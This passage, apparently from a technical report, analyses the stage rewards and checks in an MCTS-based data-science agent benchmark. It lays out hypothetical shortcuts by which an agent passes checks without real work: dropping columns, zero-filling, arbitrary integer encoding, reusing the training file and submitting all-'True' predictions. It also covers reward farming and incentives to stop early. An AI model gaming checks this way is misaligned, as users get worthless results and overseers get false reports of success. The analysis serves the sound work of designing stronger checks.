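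### Passing a stage without doing the work

The following examples are hypothetical, based on the published conditions and the list of tools. The program may contain other tests that would block some of them.

An agent has several easy ways to pass the cleaning stage. It can delete every column that has a missing value, which takes one call because the deletion tool accepts a list of columns. It can also fill every gap with zero. Zero may be a good guess for a passenger's spending at the spa, but it's a bad one for age, since it records every passenger of unknown age as a newborn. The same tool call can therefore be good work on one column and useless on another, but the stage passes either way.

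A third way is to delete every row that has a missing value. Suppose 2% of the entries are missing in each of 12 input columns, independently (an invented figure). The agent would then delete 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, of the rows. If it didn't name the columns to check, the tool could delete the whole test set, because the target column is empty in every test row. A program that checks the combined table for missing values therefore needs to ignore the target column. Otherwise an agent could pass only by deleting the test rows or inventing answers for them.

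The agent can pass the feature engineering stage by deleting every column that isn't numeric. It can also pass by replacing each distinct value with an arbitrary integer, even for the passengers' names, which are almost all different. The limit on the number of columns doesn't prevent the replacement, which adds no columns. The limit is useful against one-hot encoding, a common way to convert categories that creates a new column for each distinct value and would add thousands of columns if applied to the names.

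For the second stage, the agent could read the training file twice and call the second copy the test data. A program that only counted tables would accept this. The log records which file the agent read, so the program could easily catch this by comparing that file's path with the correct one.

For the last stage, the agent could create a table with a single column in which every entry is "True". The values are the right type and none are missing, so the table would pass unless the program also checks the log for a call to the prediction tool. Adding this event check to the state check takes little extra work, and the agent would then have to run a model as well as produce a suitable table.

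An agent could use some of these shortcuts to pass all ten stages in ten calls:

1. Read the training file.
2. Read the test file.
3. Combine the two tables.
4. Delete every input column with a missing value.
5. Replace any remaining text with arbitrary integers.
6. Split the table.
7. Separate the training inputs from the target.
8. Prepare the test inputs.
9. Fit a simple model.
10. Make predictions.

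If every column except the passenger identifier had a gap, the model would have to predict from arbitrary numbers. Almost half of the passengers disappeared in the accident, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 in the published runs. Since the modelling reward is proportional to the cross-validation score, the empty trajectory would earn about 60% of the modelling reward that a good model earns, and it would pass the other nine checks in full. (This calculation isn't in the paper.)

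A search that found both trajectories would have a basis for ranking the good model higher. The shortcut is more dangerous when trajectories that don't take it run out of budget before the modelling stage, because the search then has nothing better to compare it with.

### Two weak checks in the published runs

The published runs contain two examples of weak checks. One is the supposedly successful MCTS-Outcome run that scored at percentile 0 because the agent had lost some of the test rows through mistakes during feature engineering. The search still rewarded the fitted model and found a submission, because neither condition required all the test rows to be present.

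The check should confirm that the test rows are still present, whichever tools the agent uses. Banning the tool that filters rows would be the wrong fix. In the failed LATS run, the agent rightly used that tool to keep only the rows with known answers before fitting a model. It stored the result under a new name, so the combined table still had all its test rows.

The other example comes from the successful MCTS-Shaped run. The agent called the prediction tool, and the program confirmed that the submission had one column of true-or-false values with none missing. The instructions require two columns, one for the passenger's identifier and one for the prediction. Under the Hierarchical MCTS prompt for the same stage, the stage ends when the table is "in the correct format", so the check is weaker than the researchers' description.

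The agent also hadn't saved anything at that point in the published trace. The trace ends with the program's confirmation, so it doesn't show whether the agent saved a file afterward.

The missing identifiers did little harm on the benchmark. The run scored at the 33rd percentile, so the scorer could use its predictions. In the successful ReAct and LATS runs, the agents also saved the output of the same prediction tool without adding identifiers, and those runs scored at the 55th and 58th percentiles. The scorer probably matches predictions to answers by their order, which works as long as the order never changes. If an agent shuffled the rows by joining tables, nobody could detect the error from a single column of predictions.

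These traces are evidence of weak checks, but not of an agent that intended to cheat. In the first run, the agent lost the test rows through ordinary mistakes and scored 0 as a result. In the second, it used the prediction tool normally, and the tool returned one column. A search can reward flawed work even if the model never looks for a gap in the checks, though a model trained on the same rewards may learn to exploit one.

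### What a stronger check would test

Counting rows is the easiest improvement. The number of predictions should equal the number of rows in the test table that the agent originally loaded. Checking this takes one comparison and would have caught the MCTS-Outcome failure. Counting the test rows after every change to the combined table is even better, because the agent then learns immediately if it has lost any. The tracking columns make this possible as long as the agent doesn't delete them. The program shouldn't require the agent to keep every training row, because the agent may have good reasons to remove some, such as obvious errors.

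Checking that the submission contains each test identifier exactly once also catches duplicates and substituted rows. The designer has to specify the identifier column and the required format for each task. This is a small job for 15 Kaggle competitions but a larger one for a system that must handle any table a user uploads.

The identifier check also conflicts with the feature-engineering check. Identifiers in Spaceship Titanic are text, with a group number and a member number joined by an underscore, so a table that keeps them isn't fully numeric. The agent in the failed MCTS-Shaped run may have deleted the column for this reason. The simplest solution is to exempt the identifier from the numeric condition and leave it out only when fitting the model. The program could instead copy the identifiers from the original test table at the end, but this would attach them to the wrong predictions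 if the agent had reordered the rows.

If the task asks for a file, the program should open the file and run the same tests on its contents. In tree search, each branch has its own objects in memory, but the branches may write to the same place on disk. The successful LATS run saved its predictions under a fixed file name. If two branches used the same name, a program that only checked whether the file existed would credit the second branch with the first branch's work. Giving each branch its own folder would avoid this but use some extra storage.

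It's much harder to check whether the agent kept the useful information. A limit on the number of deleted columns would be easy to check, but it would treat every deletion as equally bad, however much information the column held. Names are nearly unique, so deleting them probably loses little, but the cabin number contains the deck and the side of the ship, which the agent in the successful LATS run turned into features.

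A better test is to fit a small, fast model before and after the stage and see whether its cross-validation score falls, which would suggest that the remaining columns are less useful for predicting the answer. With the usual five rounds of cross-validation, each comparison needs up to ten model fits, and the search may run it at hundreds of nodes. Running the test only once, just before the modelling stage, reduces this computation. The scores are also noisy. With 8,000 training rows and an accuracy of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the test would detect the loss of most of the inputs but could easily miss the loss of one mildly useful column.

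Stricter checks also reject more honest work. Suppose each of the ten checks independently rejects a good result 3% of the time. Only 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, of honest trajectories would then pass every check at the first attempt. The order gate makes each wrong rejection more harmful. It is therefore safer to reject a stage only when it breaks an exact rule, such as a missing test row or a duplicate identifier. For uncertain signs of trouble, such as a small fall in the cross-validation score, the program can give the reward and include a warning in its feedback.

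## Paying each stage once and only in order

In MCTS-Shaped, a stage that passes its check does not always earn a reward. If an agent cleans a table, spoils it and cleans it again, the once-per-trajectory rule withholds the reward for the second cleaning. If the agent fits a model before cleaning anything, the order gate withholds the reward for the model.

### The rules as an algorithm

Chittepu and colleagues state both rules in a single sentence. The simplest program that follows them keeps a record, at each node, of the stages already rewarded on the path to it. The record is empty at the root. Whenever the search adds a child node, the program does the following:

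1. Copy the parent's record to the child.
2. Find the earliest stage that isn't in the record.
3. Run the check for that stage.
4. If the stage passes, reward the child node and add the stage to its record. Otherwise, give no reward.

A stage can earn only one reward on each path, because the program never removes anything from the record. In the second step, the order gate, the program ignores a stage until all the earlier ones are in the record. With ten stages in a fixed order, the record can be a single number from 0 to 10. Each child node gets its own copy of the record, so another branch can still earn the same reward.

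The paper doesn't specify how to reward work done early. For example, if the agent loads the test data before the training data, it earns nothing at first because the first stage is still missing. It then earns the first reward when it loads the training data. If the check covers everything on the path, the agent earns the second reward at the next node, whatever it does there. If the check covers only the output of the latest tool call, the agent has to load the test data again to earn the second reward. Repeating steps 2 to 4 at the same node until a check fails would be better, because the agent would earn both rewards when it loads the training data and the search wouldn't credit an unrelated action.

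### Why the reward depends on history

In most reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Under the once-per-trajectory rule, it also depends on what the agent did before. Suppose an agent cleans a data table, earns the reward and then restores the original version. In another branch, the agent has never cleaned the table. The table is now identical in both branches, but cleaning it earns a reward only in the second.

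ML-Tool-Bench handles this by defining the state as the entire message history and the stored objects. Each node in a tree has exactly one path from the root, so it has one history and one record. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) use a similar approach to train agents, basing the extra reward on a count of the subgoals in the agent's history. They prove that potential-based shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged when it uses the history in this way.

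Some search programs merge nodes that reach the same state by different paths, which avoids exploring the same state twice. This causes problems if the program compares only the tables. In the example, the merged node could keep either of two records:

- If it keeps the record that includes cleaning, an agent that never cleaned the table can't earn the cleaning reward, but it can earn the rewards for later stages.
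- If it keeps the record without cleaning, an agent can clean the table, restore the original and return to a node where cleaning earns a reward again. It can repeat this loop as often as the budget allows.

The solution is to merge nodes only if their records also match. The order gate limits ten stages to 11 possible records. Without it, the agent can complete the stages in any combination, which gives 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible records and far fewer chances to merge.

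### One task under four rules

To compare the rules, suppose a task has three stages (clean, model and submit), each worth one point. The agent cleans a data table, undoes the cleaning, cleans it again, fits a model and submits its predictions. The last column shows a rule that adds a point when a stage becomes complete and takes it back when the stage is no longer complete.

| Step | Pay every time | Pay once | Pay once, in order | Pay for progress, charge for regress |
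|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Undo | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Clean again | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Submit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

Three of the rules give the same total here, but they differ on other trajectories:

| Trajectory | Pay every time | Pay once | Pay once, in order | Pay for progress, charge for regress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
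| Clean, model, submit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clean four times, undoing it in between, then stop | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, undo, model, submit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Model, submit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the agent earns a point every time it cleans a table, cleaning the same table four times scores more than finishing the task. The agent earns another point each time it undoes the cleaning and repeats it, so a larger search budget makes the problem worse. Collecting the same reward repeatedly is called farming.

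Charging for regress also prevents farming. If c_t is the number of stages complete after step t, the reward at that step is c_t − c_{t−1}. When we add up these rewards over a trajectory of T steps, the intermediate counts cancel:

(c_1 − c_0) + (c_2 − c_1) + … + (c_T − c_{T−1}) = c_T − c_0

A trajectory's retained credit is the total of the stage rewards it still holds when it ends. Because the agent starts with no stages complete, retained credit under this rule equals the number of stages that are complete at the end. If the agent can earn each reward only once and never loses it, retained credit also includes stages that the agent completed and later spoiled.

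### Farming and one-time rewards in earlier systems

An early example of farming comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which they trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent earned reward for moving closer to the goal rather than for reaching it, and learned to ride in circles, collecting reward indefinitely. The same paper describes a racing agent that earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap.

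An agent gains from riding in circles only if it loses less reward by moving away from the goal than it earns by moving closer. MineRL, a set of research environments built on the game Minecraft, has a navigation task that avoids this. In a version described in *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), the reward at each moment is the change in distance to the goal, so an agent that moves 20 metres closer and then 20 metres away earns nothing overall. Wiewiora (2003) notes that potential-based shaping also gives no net benefit for any cycle of states. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures of extra rewards to rewards that aren't potential-based.

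One-time rewards are common in games where the agent collects items. In MineRL's main task, the agent has to find a diamond, which requires a series of other items and tools. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the agent earns a reward the first time it completes each step in the series. The agent therefore gets no extra reward for chopping down more trees after the first.

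If each kind of item is paid for only once, extra items earn nothing even though the agent must collect enough of them to make its tools. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an entry to the MineRL competition, points out this disadvantage. The agent's only incentive to gather more wood is the later reward for the tool. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) describes a version of MineRL that rewards every item, but that version makes farming possible again.

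*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) uses a compromise in which the agent earns a reward for each item it needs until it has the required amount. This works well when the designer knows the amount in advance. A similar rule for data science could reward up to three fitted models, but the agent might fit three trivial ones, because the rule counts models without measuring their quality.

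*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simpler survival game inspired by Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and defeating a zombie. The agent earns one point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode (one play of the game). It also gains 0.1 points for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each one it loses, so it can't gain reward by getting hurt and recovering.

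A one-time reward doesn't prevent an agent from settling for easy achievements. The record of achievements resets every episode, so a learning agent can earn the same easy points each time. Hafner warns that an agent of limited capacity might master the easy tasks and ignore the hard ones. In his tests, the Rainbow agent averaged a total reward of 5.0, compared with 4.2 for PPO, although PPO sometimes reached harder achievements such as making stone tools. The difference is within the variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence of the problem.

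### Undoing a stage or doing it better

An agent in MCTS-Shaped has little reason to protect a stage once it has earned the reward. If the agent cleans the data and then adds a column with missing values, it keeps the cleaning reward. It can also earn the rewards for later stages if "completed" means that the stage once passed its check. If the missing values make a later tool call fail, the agent has to fix them to make progress, but some damage causes no error. In the MCTS-Outcome run that lost some of its test rows, the agent still fitted a model and made predictions. Under the two rules, it would have kept a reward for combining the data despite losing those rows.

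The agent also gets no direct reward for improving a stage. Suppose it fills every missing age with zero, earns the cleaning reward and then finds that the median age would be better. Correcting the ages earns nothing immediately, but if the agent hasn't fitted a model yet, it may increase the modelling reward, which is proportional to the cross-validation score. Once the agent has earned the modelling reward, correcting the ages and fitting the model again earns nothing more on that path.

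The same applies to trying a second model. If the agent's first model scores 0.76 in cross-validation and its second scores 0.80, the modelling reward reflects only the first. The once-per-trajectory rule therefore discourages an agent from comparing models within one path, but the search can still compare them by returning to the node before the first fit and trying the other model in a new branch.

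The successful MCTS-Shaped run stopped at one model, LightGBM. This incentive may have been the cause, but ReAct also stopped at one model without any stage rewards. The published MCTS-Shaped trace covers only one path, so the search may have tried other models on other paths. The agent did compare several settings of LightGBM, using a tool that tests them in one call.

The written instructions and feedback may matter more than the reward. For example, the program's message about the missing submission table would push an agent to move on from modelling. In Hierarchical MCTS, the agent had instructions to tune its models during the modelling stage, with a suggestion to try different ones. The agent in the successful run fitted a random forest after the program had confirmed that its LightGBM model passed, even though this earned no stage reward. Every agent also had an instruction in the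 task description to experiment with multiple models, but a reminder at the right moment may be more effective.

To separate these explanations, a designer could run MCTS-Shaped with the same instructions and feedback, change only the modelling reward so that a better second model also earns a reward, and count the models on each path.

### Skipping stages and taking another route

The order gate helps when an agent can pass a late check without doing the earlier work. Suppose an agent loads both files and then creates a table in which every prediction is "True". If the submission check is weak, the agent earns three of the ten rewards without the gate and two with it. The gate removes the incentive to jump to the end, although an agent can still fake each stage in turn.

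The gate also withholds rewards from good solutions that take a different route. For example, an agent could clean the training and test tables separately, fit a model and make valid predictions without combining the tables. A good reason to keep them separate is that filling missing ages with the median of both tables would let the test data influence how the training data is prepared, which many data scientists try to avoid.

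This agent would earn rewards only for loading the two files, because it would never complete the third stage and so could not earn the remaining eight. The search would score its finished submission no higher than a trajectory that had only loaded the data. The gate does enforce the benchmark's instructions, which require the agent to combine the tables. But a user who only wants good predictions would lose a valid solution because of how the agent produced it.

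The agent in the failed LATS run took a different route. It left feature engineering unfinished, filtered the combined table instead of splitting it, and appears to have skipped cleaning. The judge's notes record that it summarised the missing values, but not that it filled them in. LightGBM can work with missing inputs, so cleaning may not have been necessary, and the model did about as well in cross-validation as the one in the successful LATS run. The order gate would probably still have withheld the modelling reward.

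In Minecraft, the game enforces the order. *SEIHAI* gives the example that an agent can't mine cobblestone before it has made a wooden pickaxe. An order gate that followed the game's requirements would therefore never reject a valid route, but it would also have little effect. In data science, much of the order is only a convention, so agents can skip stages. The gate therefore has a larger effect there, but it is also more likely to reject a good solution.

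### Checking again at the end

The simplest way to handle stages that the agent later undoes is to run the checks again when the trajectory ends and remove the reward for any stage that no longer passes. In the three-stage task, this would reduce the total for "clean, undo, model, submit" from 3 to 2. This adds only one round of checks per finished trajectory, so the designer can use slow checks, such as fitting a small model to test whether the columns are still useful.

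However, the earlier rewards have already guided the search, which may have spent most of its budget below a node where the agent had ruined the data. A final check also does not cover trajectories that never finish, unless the program runs it on them when the budget runs out. The check is therefore most useful for choosing which trajectory to return.

A correct trajectory can fail some stage checks if they run at the end. For example, the agent combines the training and test data and later separates them, so a check for the combined table could fail if the agent has since replaced that table. The final check should focus on conditions that matter for the end product, such as whether every test row has a prediction.

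### Taking rewards back

With revocable credit, the program runs the checks again after every step and takes back the reward for any stage that no longer passes. This is the same as penalizing regress. The penalty reaches the search immediately, and the agent can earn the reward back by repairing the damage.

The main disadvantage is that this scheme penalizes useful steps that cause temporary damage. If a new column has a gap that the agent fills with its next call, the agent loses one point for adding the column and regains it by filling the gap, so the total is correct. But MCTS-Shaped stops at each new node and uses its immediate reward, so it would score this node −1 and might abandon the branch before the agent could fill the gap. Simulating one or two more steps would help, but each step needs more model calls. Another option is to warn the agent first and take the reward back only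 if the damage is still there after a few steps.

The designer also has to decide whether later stages keep their rewards when an earlier one is undone. If an agent spoils the cleaning after fitting a model, the program could take back only the cleaning reward, or also the rewards for every stage that depended on it. Taking back only the cleaning reward is reasonable if the model still works. Taking back all of them is more consistent with rewarding stages only in order, but the agent could then lose most of its rewards through one small mistake near the end.

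### Allowing more than one order

To avoid rejecting valid routes, a designer can replace the fixed order with a partial order, in which each stage depends only on the stages it really needs. The Kaggle task could have six stages:

| Stage | Stages it depends on |
|---|---|
| Load the training data | None |
| Load the test data | None |
| Prepare the training inputs | Load the training data |
| Prepare the test inputs | Load the test data |
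| Fit a model | Prepare the training inputs |
| Create the submission | Fit a model, prepare the test inputs |

An agent can now load the files in either order and fit a model before it prepares the test inputs. The conditions for the two preparation stages should describe the result, such as inputs that the chosen model can use, so that an agent can pass whether or not it combines the tables. If the designer kept a separate reward for combining them, agents that worked on the tables separately would still receive less reward for equally good work.

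The program has to store a set of stages instead of a number, but this is a small change. These six stages allow 13 different records, compared with seven in a fixed order. The larger drawback is that the search gets less guidance during cleaning and feature engineering, because they are now part of broader stages.

Crafter's achievements are partially ordered. Some are independent of each other, while others require a particular tool or resource. Okudo and Yamada's method also allows partial orders, but they tested only fixed orders, so their results don't show whether the extra freedom helps or slows learning.

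A designer who prefers to keep the fixed order can exempt the last stage from it, so that an agent that takes an unusual route still earns the reward for a finished submission. This is safe only if the check on the submission rejects a table of invented predictions, because the agent no longer has to complete the earlier stages first.

### Rewarding only improvement

For the modelling stage, the program can store the best cross-validation score on the path and reward the agent only for improving on it. If the first model scores 0.76 and the second scores 0.80, the agent earns 0.76 and then 0.04. A third model that scores 0.78 earns nothing. The total always equals the best score so far, so fitting the same model again doesn't increase it and a failed experiment doesn't reduce it.

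Cross-validation scores are noisy, however, and the agent can exploit the noise by trying many models. If ten equally good models had independent errors with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, as with 8,000 training rows, the best score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) That is about the difference between the models in the successful ReAct run (0.801) and the failed LATS run (0.795). Models tested on the same rows share much of their error, so the real effect would be smaller. A designer can reduce it further by rewarding only increases of at least one percentage point, but some small, real improvements would then go unrewarded.

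The agent must also make its predictions with the model it was rewarded for. Otherwise, it could earn the higher reward by fitting a good model and then predict with a worse one. The tool log records which model the agent used, so the submission check can compare that model with the best one on the path.

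## Setting the size of stage rewards, the final reward and the penalties

The once-per-trajectory rule and the order gate control which stages earn a reward. The sizes of the rewards determine whether the search prefers a branch that finishes the task to one that only collects stage rewards. Chittepu and colleagues make the modelling reward proportional to the cross-validation score and penalize each level of depth in the tree by 0.1. The text of their paper gives no amounts for the other stages, so a designer who copies MCTS-Shaped has to choose them.

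### Extra reward that cancels out

Potential-based shaping gives each state s a score called its potential, Φ(s), which is high if the state looks promising. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, state the standard formula for the extra reward when an action takes the agent from state s to state s′:

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

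The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally, and F is the change in potential.

The agent receives F in addition to the true reward. Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The intermediate potentials cancel, just as the stage counts did under the rule that penalizes regress. Every trajectory starts in the same state, so Φ(s_0) can't affect the ranking. If the last potential is also zero for every trajectory, the shaped total is the true total minus the constant Φ(s_0). The same is true of averages over many runs, so the ranking of policies (rules for choosing actions) doesn't change.

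Ng, Harada and Russell proved this theorem in 1999. They also proved that, without assumptions about the task, no other kind of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged (summarised by Müller and Kudenko).

### Returning the potential to zero

The guarantee holds only if the potential is zero in every state where a trajectory can end. Müller and Kudenko point out that this includes states where a trajectory stops because it reaches a step limit. Otherwise, the agent keeps the potential of its last state as a bonus.

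Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is the number of stages completed. An agent that completes nine stages earns nine points and loses all nine when it stops. Its total is 0, the value of an unfinished task. An agent that finishes the task also loses the nine points but receives the final reward.

Returning the potential to zero at the end is especially important if the state includes the whole history, as it does in ML-Tool-Bench. Any extra reward then fits the formula, because we can define the potential of a history as the total extra reward so far. Even a point for cleaning the same table a fourth time is a change in this potential. The formula therefore doesn't rule out any extra reward, and all of the protection comes from the return to zero.

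Returning the potential can cause a different problem in a search that uses only the latest reward. If the final reward is W and the step that finishes the task returns nine points, that step earns W − 9. With W = 5 it scores −4, even though the total for the trajectory is correct. Müller and Kudenko derive a limit that prevents this in Q-learning, a training method that estimates the value of each action. If only the goal earns a reward and all estimates start at zero, the potential just before the goal has to be smaller than the reward for reaching it. The same limit makes sense for MCTS-Shaped, which scores each new node by its immediate reward, so W should be more than 9 in this example.

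### What one-time rewards leave behind

One-time stage rewards are also changes in a potential. If γ = 1 and each stage has a fixed reward, the potential of a history can be defined as the sum of the rewards in its record. Completing a stage for the first time raises the potential by that stage's reward, and nothing lowers it.

The difference is at the end. Chittepu and colleagues describe no step that takes the rewards back, so the potential never returns to zero. Because it starts at zero, the sum above leaves only the potential of the last history, which is the retained credit:

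shaped return = true return + retained credit

All trajectories that complete every stage retain the same credit, C, so the credit doesn't change their ranking among themselves. The modelling reward is a deliberate exception, because the user wants accurate predictions. Among incomplete trajectories, the credit guides the search. The distortion arises when the search compares complete trajectories with incomplete ones.

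A system that returns the highest-scoring trajectory picks a finished one over an unfinished one for any positive final reward W, because a finished trajectory scores C + W and an unfinished one scores at most C. But the search has to find a finished trajectory first, and a small W may not be enough for that. The search decides where to look by comparing the average results of branches, and a branch that sometimes leads to a finished task can have a lower average than one that never does.

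When γ is below 1, fixed one-time rewards no longer match the formula, because it penalizes the agent for potential it already holds. At γ = 0.9, an agent that has nine points and completes a one-point stage receives 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. Müller and Kudenko show that any improvement smaller than Φ(s) · (1 − γ)/γ produces a negative extra reward. For a long task with many stages, γ = 1 is the simplest choice.

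### How large the final reward has to be

Suppose a task has nine stages worth 1 point each and a final reward W for finishing. The search is comparing two plans:

- Plan A always completes all nine stages but never finishes the task.
- Plan B finishes half the time and otherwise stops after three stages.

Plan A earns 9 points. Plan B earns 9 + W when it finishes and 3 when it doesn't, so its average is ½(9 + W) + ½ · 3 = 6 + W/2. Plan B therefore has the higher average only if W is more than 6. A user who only wants the task finished would choose plan B for any W, because plan A is worthless to them.

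In general, let p be the probability that plan B finishes, q the lower probability that plan A finishes, and K_A and K_B their average retained credit. Plan B wins when

W > (K_A − K_B) / (p − q)

In the example this is (9 − 6) / (0.5 − 0) = 6. The required reward rises quickly as finishing becomes less likely. The table keeps plan A the same and changes only how often plan B finishes:

| Chance that plan B finishes | Plan B wins if W is more than |
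|---|---|
| 90% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 10% | 54 |
| 1% | 594 |

Stage rewards are most useful when an agent rarely finishes, but this is also when the final reward must be largest to prevent gaming by partial completion.

A designer who doesn't know these probabilities can set W = C/(p − q), which is always enough because the difference in retained credit can't exceed C. If C = 9 and the search should prefer any plan that is at least five percentage points more likely to finish, a final reward of 180 is enough.

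Such a large reward makes the exploration weight in the UCT rule hard to set, because the weight has to suit the size of the rewards. If the designer sets it for totals of up to 189, a stage worth 1 point is about 0.5% of the range and barely affects the search, so the reward is effectively sparse again. If the designer sets it for the stage rewards, the search sends almost all later visits to the first finished trajectory, even if its predictions are poor. The large reward also magnifies any error in the final check. Shrinking the stage rewards instead of raising W doesn't help, because only their ratio to W matters.

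### Taking the credit back from unfinished trajectories

Another solution is to take back all the stage rewards when a trajectory ends unfinished. Plan A then earns 0 and plan B earns (9 + W)/2, so plan B wins even with no final reward. The program should still store the number of completed stages separately, because the user may want to see the trajectory that got furthest if none finishes before the budget runs out.

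If finished trajectories keep their credit, this solution adds C to the reward for finishing. That is harmless when all finished tasks are equally good, but it can favour a safe, mediocre result when quality matters. Suppose one plan always finishes with a quality of 0.5, while another finishes 70% of the time with a quality of 0.9 and otherwise fails. Their average qualities are 0.5 and 0.63, so the second plan is better. With C = 9, they earn 9.5 and 6.93 on average, so the search prefers the first. Taking the credit back from finished trajectories as well restores the correct order.

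### Choosing amounts from the chance of finishing

Equal stage rewards are easy to set up, but completing an early stage is often weak evidence of whether the agent will finish. Müller and Kudenko discuss Ng and colleagues' alternative of using the true value of a state as its potential. In a task with a single final reward W, that value is W times the chance of finishing under the best policy. Each stage then earns a reward proportional to how much it improves that chance.

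In the earlier ten-stage task, where each stage has a 0.7 chance of success, the chance of finishing is 2.8% at the start and 4.0% after the first stage is completed, so the reward for the first stage is 1.2% of W. The reward is 5% for the fifth stage, 21% for the ninth and 30% for the tenth. If a branch can't lead to a finished task, its potential is zero however many stages it has completed. For example, an agent that loses the test rows beyond recovery should lose all its credit, but it would keep a one-time reward.

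A designer could estimate these chances from earlier runs, as the fraction of runs reaching each stage that went on to finish. The estimates would reflect the performance of the current agent rather than that of the best policy. They also give very little guidance at the start of a long task, where the search often needs it most.

Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast progress. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid using the true values as the potential. When the initial estimates for all actions were −1 or 1, the agent hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. When they were 0, it learned quickly, but its results took much longer to become stable. An optimal action earned zero and any other action earned less, so the best initial estimate would have been slightly below zero. Trying an optimal action would then have raised its estimate above all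 the others. Estimates above zero made the agent try every action first, while estimates that were too low could leave it repeating poor actions it had tried early on. UCT avoids this problem by trying every new child once.

### What the depth penalty does

Chittepu and colleagues apply the penalty of 0.1 per level in all their MCTS variants to discourage long trajectories that make no progress. They don't explain how the penalty accumulates. Subtracting 0.1 from every new node would not change the search, because only the new node's immediate reward is backed up and every average would fall by the same amount. To have any effect, the penalty has to grow with depth, so that a node 20 levels down loses 2 points.

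The following calculations therefore subtract 0.1 from a trajectory's reward for each tool call, treating each call as one level. They aren't in the paper, and the stage amounts are invented.

The penalty can make it better for the agent to stop before finishing the task. An agent gains by continuing only if the reward it expects from the rest of the task is more than 0.1 times the number of calls it expects to make. Suppose it has completed nine stages, W is 5, and another six calls would give it a 10% chance of finishing. Continuing would bring an average reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.6, so the agent does better by stopping, although this leaves the user with nothing.

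The danger is greater when stage rewards are small. A designer might give each of the ten stages 0.1 so that they add up to 1. The successful MCTS-Shaped run on Spaceship Titanic took 23 calls, so it would earn 1 − 2.3 = −1.3, while an agent that did nothing would score 0. With stages worth 1 point each, the same run would earn 7.7.

The penalty can also favour a shorter, worse solution. The ten-call shortcut that deletes columns and replaces text with arbitrary integers has an accuracy of about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for an honest run. Both complete all ten stages, so their totals differ only in the modelling reward and the penalty. If the modelling reward is M times the accuracy, the honest run gains 0.3M more but loses 1.3 more for its 13 extra calls. It scores higher only if M is more than about 4.3. With M = 1, each extra call would have to raise accuracy by ten percentage points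 to offset its penalty.

Trying several models incurs a large penalty for the same reason. The successful Hierarchical MCTS run, which compared several models, made 57 more calls than the MCTS-Shaped run, and these would add 5.7 points to the penalty. If the extra calls improved accuracy by two percentage points, M would have to be at least 285 to offset the added penalty.

The penalty can also favour the right plan. If each stage in the earlier example takes two calls and finishing takes two more, plan A makes 18 calls and plan B makes 13 on average, because its failures are short. Plan A then earns 7.2 and plan B earns 4.7 + W/2, so the final reward W has to be more than 5, instead of 6, for plan B to earn more.

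The theorem explains why a charge for each step can change the best policy. With γ = 1, each charge is the change in a potential equal to −0.1 times the trajectory's length so far. Resetting this potential to zero at the end would refund the whole charge. Without the refund, shorter trajectories keep an advantage. Müller and Kudenko likewise note that adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in a task that can end. The designer may want to favor shorter trajectories because tool calls cost money, but then the penalty should match the real cost of the calls.

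The penalty may also have put MCTS-Outcome at a disadvantage. It gives no reward until the agent has fitted a model, so at first its only signal would be a penalty that grows with depth, which would push the search back towards the root. In MCTS-Shaped, the stage rewards can offset the penalty. Part of the gap between the two methods could therefore come from the penalty, but Chittepu and colleagues didn't run either method without it.

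A simple alternative is a fixed limit on the number of calls. A designer could also penalize only the calls made since the last completed stage, which better fits the stated aim of discouraging trajectories that make no progress. If the penalty is only meant to break ties, it can be tiny. With M = 1 and at most 80 calls, a penalty of 0.0001 per call adds up to at most 0.008, so it can't outweigh a difference of one percentage point in accuracy.

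### Planning with a short horizon

The guarantee assumes that the agent takes the whole trajectory into account, including the end, where the potential returns to zero. A planner with a limited horizon stops looking after H steps, and its sum ends at a state that usually has some potential left:

shaped return = true reward within H steps + γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0)

In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) use this equation to show that potential-based shaping is equivalent to scoring the last state the planner reaches. Chess programs do something similar when they stop searching after a few moves and estimate who is ahead.

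Suppose a planner searches five calls ahead. One route completes three stages by deleting most of the data, and another completes two with careful work. Neither finishes within five calls, so both have a true reward of 0. With one point per stage, the planner picks the first route. A rule that takes the points back at the end doesn't prevent this, because the search stops before the end. A search that scores only the newest node has the shortest horizon, so it depends entirely on how well the potential predicts later success.

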